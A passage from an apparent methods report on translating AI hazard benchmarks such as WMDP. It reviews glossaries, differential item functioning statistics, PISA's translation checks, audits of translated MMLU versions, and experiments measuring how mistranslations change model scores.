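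Common ways of rating translations are too lenient for multiple-choice hazard benchmarks. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) rates the accuracy of medical terms on a five-point scale. A translation can earn four points even if some terms are imprecise or colloquial, provided that professionals still understand it. That standard is sensible for a medical leaflet, but in a test item with near-synonymous options, the same small imprecision could make two answers correct.

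Automatic scores have a similar weakness. *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation for Terminology Consistency* (2021) found only a mild correlation between systems' BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one, and how often the systems used the exact required term. Lingua Custodia's small models received slightly higher quality estimates when they had no term list. A team that chose between translations by quality estimation could therefore pick the one with the worse terms.

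### Remedies and the evidence for them

The usual remedy is a glossary, a list of approved translations that the translator or software must use. Some approved translations already exist. *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* describes the World Health Organization's list of more than 8,000 generic drug names, which is available in Latin and the six official languages of the United Nations. For chemistry, Herold's main advice is to translate the naming rules before any names. But as *Catalan version of IUPAC books* notes, few national languages have a regular programme for translating those rules, so a team working in Swahili, for example, might have few existing translations to work from.

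Glossaries improve the translation of terms, at least in running text. *Dynamic Terminology Integration for COVID-19 and other Emerging Domains* (2021) found that adding a glossary made no significant difference to general quality scores but changed the scores that measure terms. Semenov and colleagues found that term lists are especially useful to systems that already translate well. This is consistent with the small models' failure to use about half of the terms on their list, so a team should count how many glossary terms appear in the translation. The team should allow for grammatical endings, or it will count correct Russian and German forms as errors.

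A glossary can also spread mistakes. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) gave language models misleading reference material along with the text to translate, and their translations got worse. Results were similar on a terminology test in three language pairs. A wrong glossary entry may be worse than an isolated error because it affects every item that contains the term, and the repeated use makes the mistake look deliberate.

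A team can treat code, commands and gene symbols as protected strings. A program replaces each one with a neutral marker before translation, restores the original afterwards, and confirms that every string is present and unchanged. This is more reliable than telling a language model to leave the code alone, because the final check doesn't depend on the model following the instruction. However, someone still has to decide whether "cat" is a command or an animal in each item, and the marker hides grammatical information that the surrounding sentence may need.

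Chemical names allow a stricter check because they refer to structures. Schlecht recommends looking up each compound by structure or registry number (a unique code for each substance) in a database that lists names in several languages. Wikidata, for instance, has the name of aspirin's active ingredient in more than 100 languages. Software can also convert a translated name into a structure and compare it with the original. Unlike an exact comparison of names, this would catch a wrong character but accept a harmless synonym. It would not catch the error in the pyridine item, where the molecule is right but the position numbers have changed. Xu and colleagues add that most name-to-structure software reads only English names. The codes and structures should stay in the team's records, since printing them in the item could make the question easier.

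None of these checks can show whether two near-synonyms are still distinct in the new language, so a subject expert has to review the item. There is little direct evidence that expert review improves accuracy. *HealMed* found that it changed the estimates, probably making them more accurate, but the change alone doesn't prove that. Editing without subject knowledge can introduce errors. In an interview for the American Translators Association's *Chemical Names, Chemical Structures* (2023), a translator recalls an editor who changed several correct chemical names in a patent, which the translator then had to change back. For an item with close distractors, it is useful for the reviewer to write down, in the new language, why each wrong option is wrong. If the reviewer can't do that for one of them, the translation has probably lost the distinction.

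## Evidence from translated examinations for people

Educational researchers have studied for decades how translation changes the difficulty of test items, by comparing the answers of people who took the same test in different languages. Most of this work concerns school and university entrance examinations, so it applies only indirectly to hazard benchmarks.

### Differential item functioning step by step

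Suppose Spanish-speaking students do worse than English-speaking students on a translated physics item. The translation may be flawed, or the Spanish-speaking students may know less physics. To distinguish these explanations, researchers look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when equally able people in two language groups have different chances of answering an item correctly.

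Analysts first sort test-takers into bands by total score. Within each band, they compare the two groups' success on a single item. They flag the item if a gap persists across the bands and is too large to be chance.

For example, a question that asks which element combines with oxygen to form water gives away its answer in German, because the word for hydrogen, *Wasserstoff*, contains the word for water. The table shows invented results for 400 German readers and 400 English readers.

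| Total score on the test | German readers correct | English readers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 of 300 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| High | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Everyone | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |

The bottom row suggests that the item is slightly harder in German. But German readers do better than English readers in both bands, and their overall figure is lower only because more of them had low scores. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one number. In band $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of German readers who were right and wrong, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same for English readers, and $N_k$ the total. Then

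$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k} = \frac{27 + 13.5}{12 + 6} = 2.25.$$

At the same level of ability, the odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times as high in German. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no differential item functioning (DIF).

DIF analysis can find items that behave differently from the rest, but it can't show that the whole translated test is as hard as the original, which matters a great deal for hazard benchmarks. The total scores used for matching come from the same translated items. If translation made every item equally harder, the German readers' totals would fall too, the analysis would match them with weaker English readers, and no item would stand out. *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments*, a review of the field by Badham, Oliveri and Sireci (2025), describes this reasoning as somewhat circular.

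### An entrance test in Hebrew and Russian

In 1999 Avi Allalouf, Ronald Hambleton and Stephen Sireci used the Mantel-Haenszel method on the verbal reasoning part of Israel's university entrance test, which its developers write in Hebrew and translate into Russian. The items were analogies, sentence completions, logic questions and reading comprehension. Bilingual translators and subject specialists then examined the items that the method flagged as working differently in the two languages and suggested a reason for each.

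They identified four kinds of cause for DIF: a word could be common in one language and rare in the other, the translation could change the content, the format of the item could change, or the subject could be more familiar to one group. Only the change of content is clearly a translation mistake. The other three can occur in a faithful translation, so correcting errors would not remove all the DIF.

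A follow-up study, *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018), tested whether rewriting the items helps. A panel revised 37 of the flagged items and gave them to new examinees. DIF fell in 27 of them, significantly in 12, and rose in eight, significantly in two. Part of the improvement may be regression to the mean, because items picked for extreme results tend to look less extreme the next time. DIF still rose in about a fifth of the items, even though the panel knew what was wrong with them, which is a good reason to test revised items again.

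Verbal reasoning items are hard to translate because their wording is part of what they test. According to Badham and colleagues, the Israeli test now has vocabulary and analogy items written separately for each language, while its quantitative items are still translated. WMDP items test technical knowledge, so they should translate better than analogies do. Differences in word difficulty are most likely to affect them, since a technical term can be familiar in one language and obscure in another.

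### Science examinations

Science tests are closer to WMDP, and the results of studies on them vary widely. Badham and colleagues cite a 2005 comparison by Ercikan and Koh, in which 79% of science items in an international test showed DIF between France and the United States. In a 2020 study of another international science test, Alatli attributed DIF in about 35% of the items to translation.

These percentages can't be read as rates of bad translation, because French and American pupils also follow different curricula, and a topic that one country teaches earlier will look easier there however good the translation is. A 2021 study by Gökçe and colleagues helps separate the two influences by comparing mathematics results between countries that share a language, between language groups within one country, and between groups that differ in both language and country. DIF was smallest when the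 language was the same and largest when both differed. Language clearly contributes to DIF, but some DIF appears even without translation.

Even simple scientific vocabulary can be harder in one language than in another. El Masri and colleagues, whose 2016 study the same review describes, noted that the word for "crescent", as in "crescent moon", is more common in French and Arabic than in English, and that Latin abbreviations for chemical elements are an extra burden for pupils reading Arabic script. A language model's training data probably includes these symbols in Arabic text often enough for this burden to matter less.

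Linguistic complexity seems to explain only a small part of DIF. McGrane and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse items with large DIF in the International Baccalaureate's science examinations, and differences in complexity accounted for at most 11% of the variation in DIF. So a team can't expect to find most of its problem items by measuring sentence length or grammatical complexity.

Differential item functioning (DIF) doesn't always change the total score. Oliveri and colleagues (2012) found it in three of ten mathematics items in English and French, but the differences largely cancelled out over the whole test. Translation can make items easier as well as harder. The National Academies' *Methodological Advances in Cross-National Surveys of Educational Achievement* (2002) describes an international assessment in which one country's translators simplified the language of the mathematics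 items by a grade level, which made the items easier and made comparisons with other countries meaningless.

Counting on such cancelling in a translated hazard benchmark would be risky. The translation errors that Thellmann and colleagues studied in MMLU and similar sets lowered model accuracy on average. Examination boards also review and try out their translations, while a benchmark team may publish machine translations with little checking.

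### How testing organisations check translations

The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), from the International Test Commission, are the main international standard. They contain 18 guidelines, with three on what to settle before starting, five on test development, four on confirmation, and two each on administration, on scoring and interpretation, and on documentation. Translating the words is therefore a fairly small part of the job. The first edition already called for test developers to provide both expert judgement of the language and statistics from test takers as evidence that the versions are equivalent.

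*Translation Equivalence across PISA Countries* (Grisay, de Jong and colleagues, 2007) describes how PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, handled translation in its 2006 round. PISA's verifiers checked 77 national versions in 42 languages.

The organisers prepare two source versions, in English and French, with notes on likely translation problems. They recommend that each country make two separate translations, one from each source, and then reconcile them into a single version. A committee of national experts reviews terminology and content. A professional translator trained by the organisers then compares the result with both sources and proposes corrections.

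Each country then gives the items to students in a field trial. The organisers analyse the answers and send each country a "dodgy items list" of questions that produced unusual results there. If the national team finds a plausible explanation, it corrects the item. If an item also produces unusual results in the main study, the analysts may drop it from that country's results.

Making two translations has an advantage over back-translation, in which someone translates the new text back into the original language and compares the result with the source. Badham and colleagues cite a PISA reading passage whose irony disappeared in literal translations. The people reconciling two versions noticed the loss, but back-translation would probably have missed it, because a literal translation translates back easily into the original words.

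The field trial can also expose faults in the original questions. Before their main analysis, Grisay and colleagues removed about 46 science items that had severe flaws in both source versions and in many countries, leaving 201. They checked whether the same items were easy or hard across 70 national versions. A single shared pattern explained 79% of the variation in difficulty. Difficulty was somewhat more consistent for multiple-choice items (81%) than for open questions (75%), which is mildly encouraging for WMDP.

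Some versions differed greatly from the average. In a group of mostly Middle Eastern and Asian versions, between 20% and 43% of the variation in item difficulty fitted neither the shared pattern nor random error. This group included versions from Japan and Korea, where students scored very well, so high scores do not prove that the items work as they do elsewhere. The unexplained variation correlated strongly with whether the language was Indo-European (0.75) and only weakly with the number of serious translation errors verifiers had found (0.20). The weak correlation is unsurprising because the countries had corrected most of those errors before the trial. Differences in language also overlapped with differences in curriculum and national wealth. Still, this expensive procedure did not produce equally good results in every language.

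Guillermo Solano-Flores, an education researcher, has developed a theory that helps explain why. *Research on PISA*, a volume from a 2009 conference, includes an application of it to science and mathematics items in Mexico's Spanish version of PISA 2006. The theory defines translation error as a lack of equivalence between the two versions in design, language or content. Some errors come from the translator, and others from differences in how languages express meaning. Under this theory, some error is inevitable and an item can have several kinds at once, so the review panel included teachers, translators, a linguist and a test developer.

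Solano-Flores also notes that test developers usually revise and try out the original test many times, while translators get much less time. The same could easily happen with WMDP, because the experts' approval of the English items does not cover a Swahili version.

Evidence that such errors affect performance comes from Mexico's version of TIMSS, another international test of mathematics and science. Researchers later rated the translation errors in each item of the 1995 test. Error severity correlated fairly strongly with the share of students who answered correctly. However, *The Mexican Translation of TIMSS-1995* notes that the researchers had no data on individual students, so they couldn't match students by ability as a DIF analysis does. Long, difficult questions may also be harder to translate, which would produce a correlation even if the errors did little harm.

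### Applying the method to language models

A researcher can give every item in every language to a hundred language models, but no school system could test its pupils this way. The closest equivalent in educational testing is a bilingual design, in which the same people take both versions of a test. Ong and Sireci used this design in 2008 with pupils who took a 40-item mathematics test in English and Malay, and seven items showed differential item functioning (DIF).

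A bilingual design assumes that the examinees are about equally proficient in both languages. Most models are not. The Rasch model, a standard tool in test analysis, shows why this is a problem. It gives the probability that examinee $j$ answers item $i$ correctly as

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the examinee's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. Lowering every model's ability in Swahili by one unit therefore has exactly the same effect as making every Swahili item one unit harder:

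$$\sigma\big((\theta_j - 1) - b_i\big) = \sigma\big(\theta_j - (b_i + 1)\big).$$

Testing more models cannot show whether a translated item is harder or the models are less able in that language. An evaluator has to add an assumption, and researchers have made opposite ones. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, assumes that an item is equally difficult in all languages and attributes every difference to the model's ability. That is reasonable if the translations are sound, but if they are faulty, an evaluator who assumes this would mistake translation errors for missing knowledge.

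Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, instead let the difficulty of items vary. They gave 103 models 400 MMLU items in each of seven languages. Their anchors, the fixed points that put two languages on the same scale, were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between those languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English, relative to the anchors.

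On average, 31.8% of the tested items showed significant DIF. The share was between 21% and 27% for Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, and 69% for Swahili. Across this benchmark and a translated set of arithmetic problems, the shift for a flagged item changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty.

These numbers are large, but Dhar and colleagues did not examine why the items were flagged, so the 31.8% is not a mistranslation rate. Some items may have been flagged because the models were trained on more text about the subject in one language, much as a curriculum affects pupils' answers.

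Guessing could also inflate the Swahili figure. If weak models guess at most Swahili items, they get about a quarter right whether the English originals were easy or hard. Easy items then appear to have become much harder, and hard ones easier. Grisay and colleagues saw a similar pattern among students in many low-scoring countries, where the easiest items looked harder than expected and the hardest looked easier. The Rasch model that Dhar and colleagues used for their DIF test does not account for guessing.

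A statistical test of this kind also treats the examinees as independent, but all 103 were openly available models, and many open models are variants of a few base models trained on overlapping text. Ten versions of one model making the same mistake provide much less evidence than ten unrelated students making it. The effective sample size is probably well below 103, which would make some of the flags less certain than they appear. All 103 models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are much larger and may behave differently.

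The results for science subjects are mixed. The order of items from easiest to hardest was more consistent between languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, and the paper recommends treating science and technology items as more stable. But its DIF test flagged 45% of the items in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the highest share of any subject group, compared with 26% in medicine and 24% in the humanities. A team translating WMDP should not assume that technical items will work the same way in another language.

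In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to MultiJail, the set of translated unsafe requests. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how individual requests shifted between languages, although severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme cases. The 1% figure may not apply to multiple-choice items, which tolerate small errors less well than refusal tests do. The extreme cases are more useful, because they show that the statistics can help a reviewer find real mistranslations.

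No DIF analysis of translated hazard items appears to have been published. A team that ran one could use the flags as PISA uses its list, to choose which items an expert should read first. It would still have to check a random sample of the unflagged items. An invalid key may go unflagged if the models have memorized the English answer, and a fault that affects every item equally will produce no flags.

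## Audits of translated MMLU and similar benchmarks

A statistical flag shows that an item behaves oddly in one language, but someone has to read the item to tell whether the translation is at fault. Several teams have inspected translated benchmarks, by hand or with software. None of the published audits seems to cover a translated hazard benchmark, so the closest evidence comes from translated MMLU.

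### The translated versions of MMLU

The main translated versions of MMLU differ in who translated them and how much anyone checked the translations. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) describes Okapi, MMMLU and the paper's own version, Global-MMLU. Many of the faulty items discussed earlier come from EU20, a set of DeepL translations.

| Version | Translator | Languages besides English | Human checking |
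|---|---|---|---|
| Okapi | ChatGPT | 26 | None that was systematic |
| EU20 | DeepL | 20 | None that was systematic |
| MMMLU | Professional translators | 14 | Human translation throughout |
| Global-MMLU | Google Translate, with MMMLU's text for 10 languages | 41 | Paid reviewers in 4 languages, community reviewers in 11 |

Global-MMLU's translation method varies by language. The German text is MMMLU's professional translation, the French is Google Translate output partly edited by paid reviewers, and the Polish is unedited Google Translate output. Comparing a model's German and Polish scores therefore also compares two translation methods.

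MMLU-ProX is a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, a harder English successor to MMLU with up to ten options per item. Random guessing among ten options scores 10%, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. *Recovered in Translation* also describes MuBench, which contains machine translations of MMLU and other benchmarks in 61 languages. Experts evaluated 30,000 of its 3.9 million samples, in only 15 of the languages.

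### What Global-MMLU's reviewers changed

Singh and colleagues translated all of MMLU with Google Translate after finding that its output was closer to MMMLU's human translations in every subject group than that of GPT-3.5, the model used for Okapi's translation. Reviewers then saw machine translations beside the English originals and accepted or edited each one. Paid professionals reviewed Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and community reviewers worked on 11 other languages.

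The reviewers made 7,565 edits, which Singh and colleagues give as 36.9% of the samples reviewed. In their appendix, they report that people fully reviewed 37% of all available samples and edited 12.3% of them. This is about one edit for every three reviewed samples, which roughly agrees with the first figure.

Professionals edited 789 items per language on average, and community reviewers edited 362. Singh and colleagues think the difference probably reflects how much time and money each group had. Many community reviewers contributed only one or two annotations. Edit counts therefore don't show that Google translates Hindi worse than Czech.

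Edits are also an imperfect sign of invalid keys. A reviewer might rewrite a sentence because it sounds stiff, which has no effect on the correct answer, and can also accept an item whose key is invalid. Suppose the question is "Which element is the main material in computer chips?" and the key is silicon. If the Spanish version has *silicona* instead of *silicio*, the key refers to silicone, a rubbery sealant material. Silicone is not an element, so the question has no correct answer. But *silicona* is an ordinary Spanish word that looks like "silicon", and a fluent speaker who knows little chemistry may well accept it. Singh and colleagues chose their professional reviewers mainly for self-reported language proficiency. The reviewers' task was to compare two texts, which they could do without working out the answer.

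The edits are more useful as evidence about the items that nobody reviewed. The professionals made 789 edits per language, or 38.5% of the items they reviewed, which implies that they reviewed about 2,050 of MMLU's 14,042 items in each language. If the remaining 12,000 or so need changes equally often, each of those four languages still has about 4,600 items that a reviewer would have edited. *Recovered in Translation* says that humans corrected about 20% of Global-MMLU, which looks too high, since 789 is less than 6% of the items in a language.

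Reviewers changed answer options more, relative to their length, in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than in any other subject group. This suggests that translated WMDP options may also need heavy correction. The evidence is weak, though, because technical options are often short, and correcting one word in a two-word option counts as a large change.

### The EU20 audit

In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited EU20 with software. They checked the files for structural faults, scored the translations with a quality-estimation model, and used language models to mark individual errors.

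The position of the correct answer matched the English file in every multiple-choice dataset, which shows only that the software copied the key. The structural check was more useful for finding missing text. Of 280,840 translated MMLU test items, 678 had an empty question or answer option (0.24%, or about 34 per language). At the same rate, a translated WMDP would have about nine such items, which would hardly change a score and which a program can find in seconds.

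Missing text was more common in HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the best ending for an unfinished passage. Of its 10,042 English items, 327 had empty answer options in at least one translation. DeepL seems to have had trouble with options that were sentence fragments. Exam questions often have fragments as options too, so a team that translates WMDP with DeepL should check for empty options.

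Some of the errors were unrelated to language. In the translated HellaSwag, the worked examples shown to a model before each question came from the test set, so they could occasionally include the answer to that question. Thellmann and colleagues calculated that this could raise a score by at most 0.08 percentage points.

They then scored the translations with xCOMET-XXL, a neural network that estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. It can compare a translation with the English text alone, which is called reference-free scoring, or also with a human translation. Depending on the language, the median reference-free score was 0.83 to 0.94 for MMLU, 0.97 to 0.98 for ARC, a set of mostly short school science questions, and 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag. Across the five benchmarks, German, Danish and Swedish had the highest scores and Latvian the lowest.

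Longer items scored worse. In MMLU, the correlation between length and score ranged from about −0.39 to −0.68, depending on the language. A longer text simply has more places for something to go wrong. If each word independently had a 0.5% chance of a translation error, the chance of at least one error would be

$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 18\%$$

in an item of 40 words, and 45% in one of 120 words. It is also possible that xCOMET-XXL is too harsh on long texts, and the correlation alone can't rule that out. WMDP items that contain code or captured network data are likely to be long, so it makes sense to check them early.

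### Why DeepL outscored human translators

Thellmann and colleagues also compared three versions of the same 2,378 MMLU items in five languages. DeepL's text had the highest median reference-free score in all five, including two in which professional translators produced the Global-MMLU text.

| Language | EU20 (DeepL) | Okapi (ChatGPT) | Global-MMLU | Origin of the Global-MMLU text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
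| German | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Professional translation |
| Italian | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | Professional translation |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | Google Translate with professional edits |
| French | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | Google Translate with professional edits |
| Romanian | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | Google Translate with community edits |

In Spanish, French and Romanian, much of the Global-MMLU text may be Google Translate output that no reviewer changed, so its lower scores are weak evidence about human editing. German and Italian are a better test. The gap there is only 0.01, so DeepL may really have matched the professionals. But Thellmann and colleagues suspect that DeepL's phrasing and word endings happen to suit the metric. A professional who restructures a sentence to read naturally moves further from the English wording, which may lower a score based only on the English and the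 translation.

These scores are a poor guide to whether a test still works, even if they rank translations correctly. xCOMET-XXL does not take the answer key into account, so it cannot penalize an error such as *silicona* more heavily for being in the key. The median also does not show how bad the worst items are, and could still be 0.96 if 5% of the German items had invalid keys.

### Language models as judges

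In the last part of the audit, three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large) marked errors in the translations. Thellmann and colleagues counted a type of error in an item if at least two models had marked it. By this rule, about 150 to 322 of every 1,000 MMLU items had an accuracy error, depending on the language. The models rated 81.9% of the agreed accuracy errors as major, which meant that they impaired the meaning. Taken at face value, these figures imply that between 12% and 26% of the items had a serious error of meaning.

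The same research group, Thellmann and colleagues, later tested the judges against professional translators, who marked the errors in 225 EU20 items, 25 in each of nine languages. Llama 4 found 8% of the marked passages, GPT-4o-mini 9%, Mistral Large 17% and the newer GPT-5.2 44%. Some of the misses are disagreements about where an error begins and ends, so these percentages probably understate the errors the models detected.

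The low detection rates suggest that the audit missed many errors. However, the three older judges also sometimes marked answer options as mistranslated when the translation was plausible, especially in multiple-choice items, and they counted faults in the English text as translation errors more often than the human translators did. The true number of accuracy errors could therefore be higher or lower than the audit's figures. The human marks are also an imperfect standard, because only one translator worked on each language.

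*PISA-Bench* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its team used GPT-4 to translate questions from the PISA school tests, and native speakers checked 50 items in each of five languages. Between 76% and 88% of the items had no errors, and the reviewers found only five major errors among the 250 items. An automatic judge had flagged more errors than the reviewers, and the paper suggests that it "might be overly critical".

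Those five languages were Chinese, German, French, Italian and Spanish, all of which have plenty of text for training translation models. The samples were also small. The reviewers found no major errors in French, but even if 6% of all the French items had one, a sample of 50 would contain none about one time in twenty, because $0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$.

### Errors already in the English items

Some MMLU items were faulty before anyone translated them. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 English items, 100 from each subject. They published the results as MMLU-Redux and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU items contain an error. About 3.6% of all items have a wrong answer marked as correct, no correct answer, or more than one correct answer. The other faulty items are unclear in some way.

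The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. The table gives the number of faulty items among the 100 checked in each of six subjects related to WMDP.

| Subject | Any fault | Wrong option marked as correct | No correct option, or several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 8 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | 2 |
| High school biology | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Computer security | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| High school chemistry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
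| Medical genetics | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the virology questions with wrong answer keys are easy, and Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when software extracted the questions from a textbook. In college chemistry, software had split some long questions so that part of the question became option A and the original option D disappeared. The virology count is less certain than the chemistry one because the experts agreed less about which items were faulty. Their agreement was 0.67 for virology and 0.95 for college chemistry (1 is perfect agreement).

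The virology errors made models look much worse at virology than they were. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on the whole English virology sample, but between 86% and 93% on the items without errors.

A translated version has the same faults. If the English file has a wrong key, copying the key by program puts the mistake into all 20 EU20 languages, and it passes the structural check because the keys match. Gema and colleagues also found that errors from MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro, so MMLU-ProX may have them in every language it covers.

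Translators can copy a fault in the original wording or quietly repair it. Thellmann and colleagues give examples of both from ARC. One English item has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake as *terrestrische Pflanzen*. Another has the clumsy phrase "rate of speed", which the Danish version simplifies to "speed".

A fault copied into the translation affects both versions in much the same way, so it does little harm to a comparison between them, although both scores may be too low. Repairing the fault only in the translation can make the comparison unfair. Suppose a misprint has turned an English question into "Which of these is a terrestrial plant?", with the options Mars, Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune. If the German translator writes *Planet*, the German question has a correct answer, Mars, and the English one has none. A model might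 guess what the English question was meant to ask, but the German item is still easier. A translator who notices a fault should report it so that the team can correct the English item too.

As in the PISA field trial, checking translations can expose faults in the original. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes corrections to MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems. The team changed 22 of the English questions (8.8%) to make them clearer. They found most of the ambiguous ones because the translations kept failing validation checks. When an item causes problems in many languages, the English wording is a likely cause.

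### Possible errors in WMDP itself

There seems to be no published audit of wrong answer keys in WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues looked for a different problem, biology items that models could answer without seeing the question. Seven small open models, including their own baseline, all scored about 8 to 10 percentage points lower on the more robust subset than on the full biology set. Items in that subset could still have wrong keys.

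WMDP's biology items are probably much sounder than MMLU's virology items. Experts checked every WMDP item, while students gathered MMLU's questions from free online sources. GPT-4 also scored 82% on WMDP biology, which makes an error rate like MMLU virology's very unlikely, because faulty items held comparable models to about 60% there. The same reasoning doesn't apply to WMDP's cybersecurity items. GPT-4 scored 55% on those, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of the shortfall came from hard questions rather than wrong answer keys.

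In an audit of an English bioengineering benchmark, *BioEVAL* (2026) mixed the 20 items that the fewest models had answered correctly with 20 that every model had answered correctly, and sent all 40 to 17 experts. Their reviews led to recommendations to revise or remove 16 of the hardest items but only five of the easiest. Some of the revisions may have been small, so these figures are not counts of wrong answer keys. Still, a WMDP team could reasonably start by checking the items that strong models get wrong in English. It shouldn't estimate the overall error rate from those items, because they are likely to be much worse than average.

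### How many translated items have a different answer

None of these audits reports the share of translated items with an invalid answer key, the figure a hazard evaluator most needs. Reviewers edited about a third of the Global-MMLU samples they checked, the EU20 judges found accuracy errors in 15% to 32% of MMLU items, and native speakers found major errors in 2% of the PISA translations. These figures measure different things, so they can't simply be averaged.

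*Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* comes closer to measuring the share of invalid keys because it counted changed answers. Two OpenAI models answered 19 of the physics test's questions correctly every time in English, and none of the 19 needed an image. After machine translation into 53 languages, 18 of 1,007 responses (1.8%) were wrong. Some of those 18 may have been wrong by chance, or because the model failed to reason in the new language or to translate its answer back into English. The model may also have recognised some damaged items and answered them correctly anyway. The share of invalid keys could therefore be above or below 1.8%.

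To count invalid keys directly, subject experts would have to answer a sample of items from the translated text alone. They would also have to check the English items, or errors already in the English would be counted as translation errors. The sample would need to be fairly large. Finding no invalid keys in 25 items per language, the number used in the EU20 follow-up, would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 11%. Finding none in 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

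## Experiments that compare translations of the same questions

Counting invalid answer keys directly takes experts and time. An easier way to test a translation is to give a model two versions of the same questions and compare its scores. If the model, prompt and scoring program stay the same, scores on two Spanish versions can differ only because of wording or chance. A gap between English and Spanish scores has more possible causes, and separating them takes further comparisons. All the experiments below used harmless questions.

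### Questions that GPT-4 failed only in Spanish

Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, ran an early experiment of this kind on MMLU. They translated 1,194 questions on general knowledge, philosophy and US foreign policy into Spanish twice, once with Azure Translator and once with ChatGPT. GPT-4 answered all three versions. It got 93 questions wrong in English, 141 in the Azure translation and 134 in the ChatGPT translation, so its accuracy fell from 92% in English to 88% with Azure and 89% with ChatGPT.

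Two experts read every question that GPT-4 had answered correctly in English but not in Spanish. The researchers corrected the faulty translations and gave GPT-4 the corrected questions.

| Translator | Right in English, wrong in Spanish | Faulty translation | Right after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 69 | 59 | 34 |
| ChatGPT | 57 | 25 | 14 or 16 |

(The last figure is uncertain because the published count and percentage disagree for one subject.)

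In one question, the correct answer was the landscape painter John Constable. Azure translated his name as *Juan Alguacil*, treating "Constable" as a job title, but left the other three painters' names unchanged. GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. Another question asked about the "American multiplication table", a phrase for the growth of the US population. Both programs translated it literally, and GPT-4 answered both versions incorrectly. Plaza and colleagues concluded that the phrase has no Spanish translation, so a better translation could not have fixed the question.

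Correction probably rescued fewer than 34 questions. Rescuing all 34 would raise the Azure score by 2.8 points and close most of the four-point gap with English. But GPT-4 also got 21 questions right in the Azure version that it had got wrong in English. Translation seldom improves a question, so most of those 21 changes were probably due to chance or small differences in wording, and a similar number of the 69 failures may have been too. Plaza and colleagues don't report giving GPT-4 the uncorrected questions a second time, which would have shown how many it could get right by trying again. They also didn't look for faults in the questions that GPT-4 answered correctly in Spanish, so the experiment can't show how many questions the translators damaged.

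### Correcting the questions and the scoring program

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* separates two causes of a language gap. The researchers tested 11 models on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. The answers are numbers, which a program extracts from each reply. Their first program assumed English formatting, so it read the French *2.000* (two thousand) as 2 and marked correct answers in Bengali numerals as wrong.

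They corrected the questions and the program, then measured the effect of each change separately. The table shows four of their results as percentage accuracy.

| Model and language | Original | New program only | Corrected questions only | Both | English with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
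| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Japanese | 92.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 99.6 |

Faulty questions and faulty scoring contributed about equally to GPT-5's low French score. The scoring program was the main cause of Gemma's low Bengali score, and faulty questions were the only cause of Gemini's low Japanese score. Fixing the questions or the scoring helped GPT OSS 20B little in Swahili, where a gap of 18 points remained. For the strongest models, the fixes reduced the largest difference between any two languages to two points or less.

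Professional translators wrote the original versions. Their German version changed "5 less" to "5 times less" and dropped the "not" from a question about girls who were not in the scouts. The researchers fixed the translations by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to retranslate the questions.

The result is less impressive than it looks because of how the researchers chose what to correct. They retranslated a question when most of the strong models failed it, then translated it again or reworded the original if the models still failed. This procedure tends to close the gap even if some of the failures came from the models rather than the translations. It also misses errors that don't stop models from answering correctly. One German question had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and the researchers found the mistake only by reading the question, because most models had inferred the correct day.

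### Automated translation pipelines

A translation pipeline adds steps around the translation model so that software can catch some of its errors. *Recovered in Translation* compares four designs. The simplest translates an item once, with an optional check afterwards. Best-of-N writes several translations, marks each from 1 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest mark. Universal Self-Improvement (USI) merges the best parts of several translations. Translation Ranking (T-RANK) is the most elaborate, and with five translations it works as follows:

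1. The model writes five translations of the whole item, with enough randomness to make them differ.
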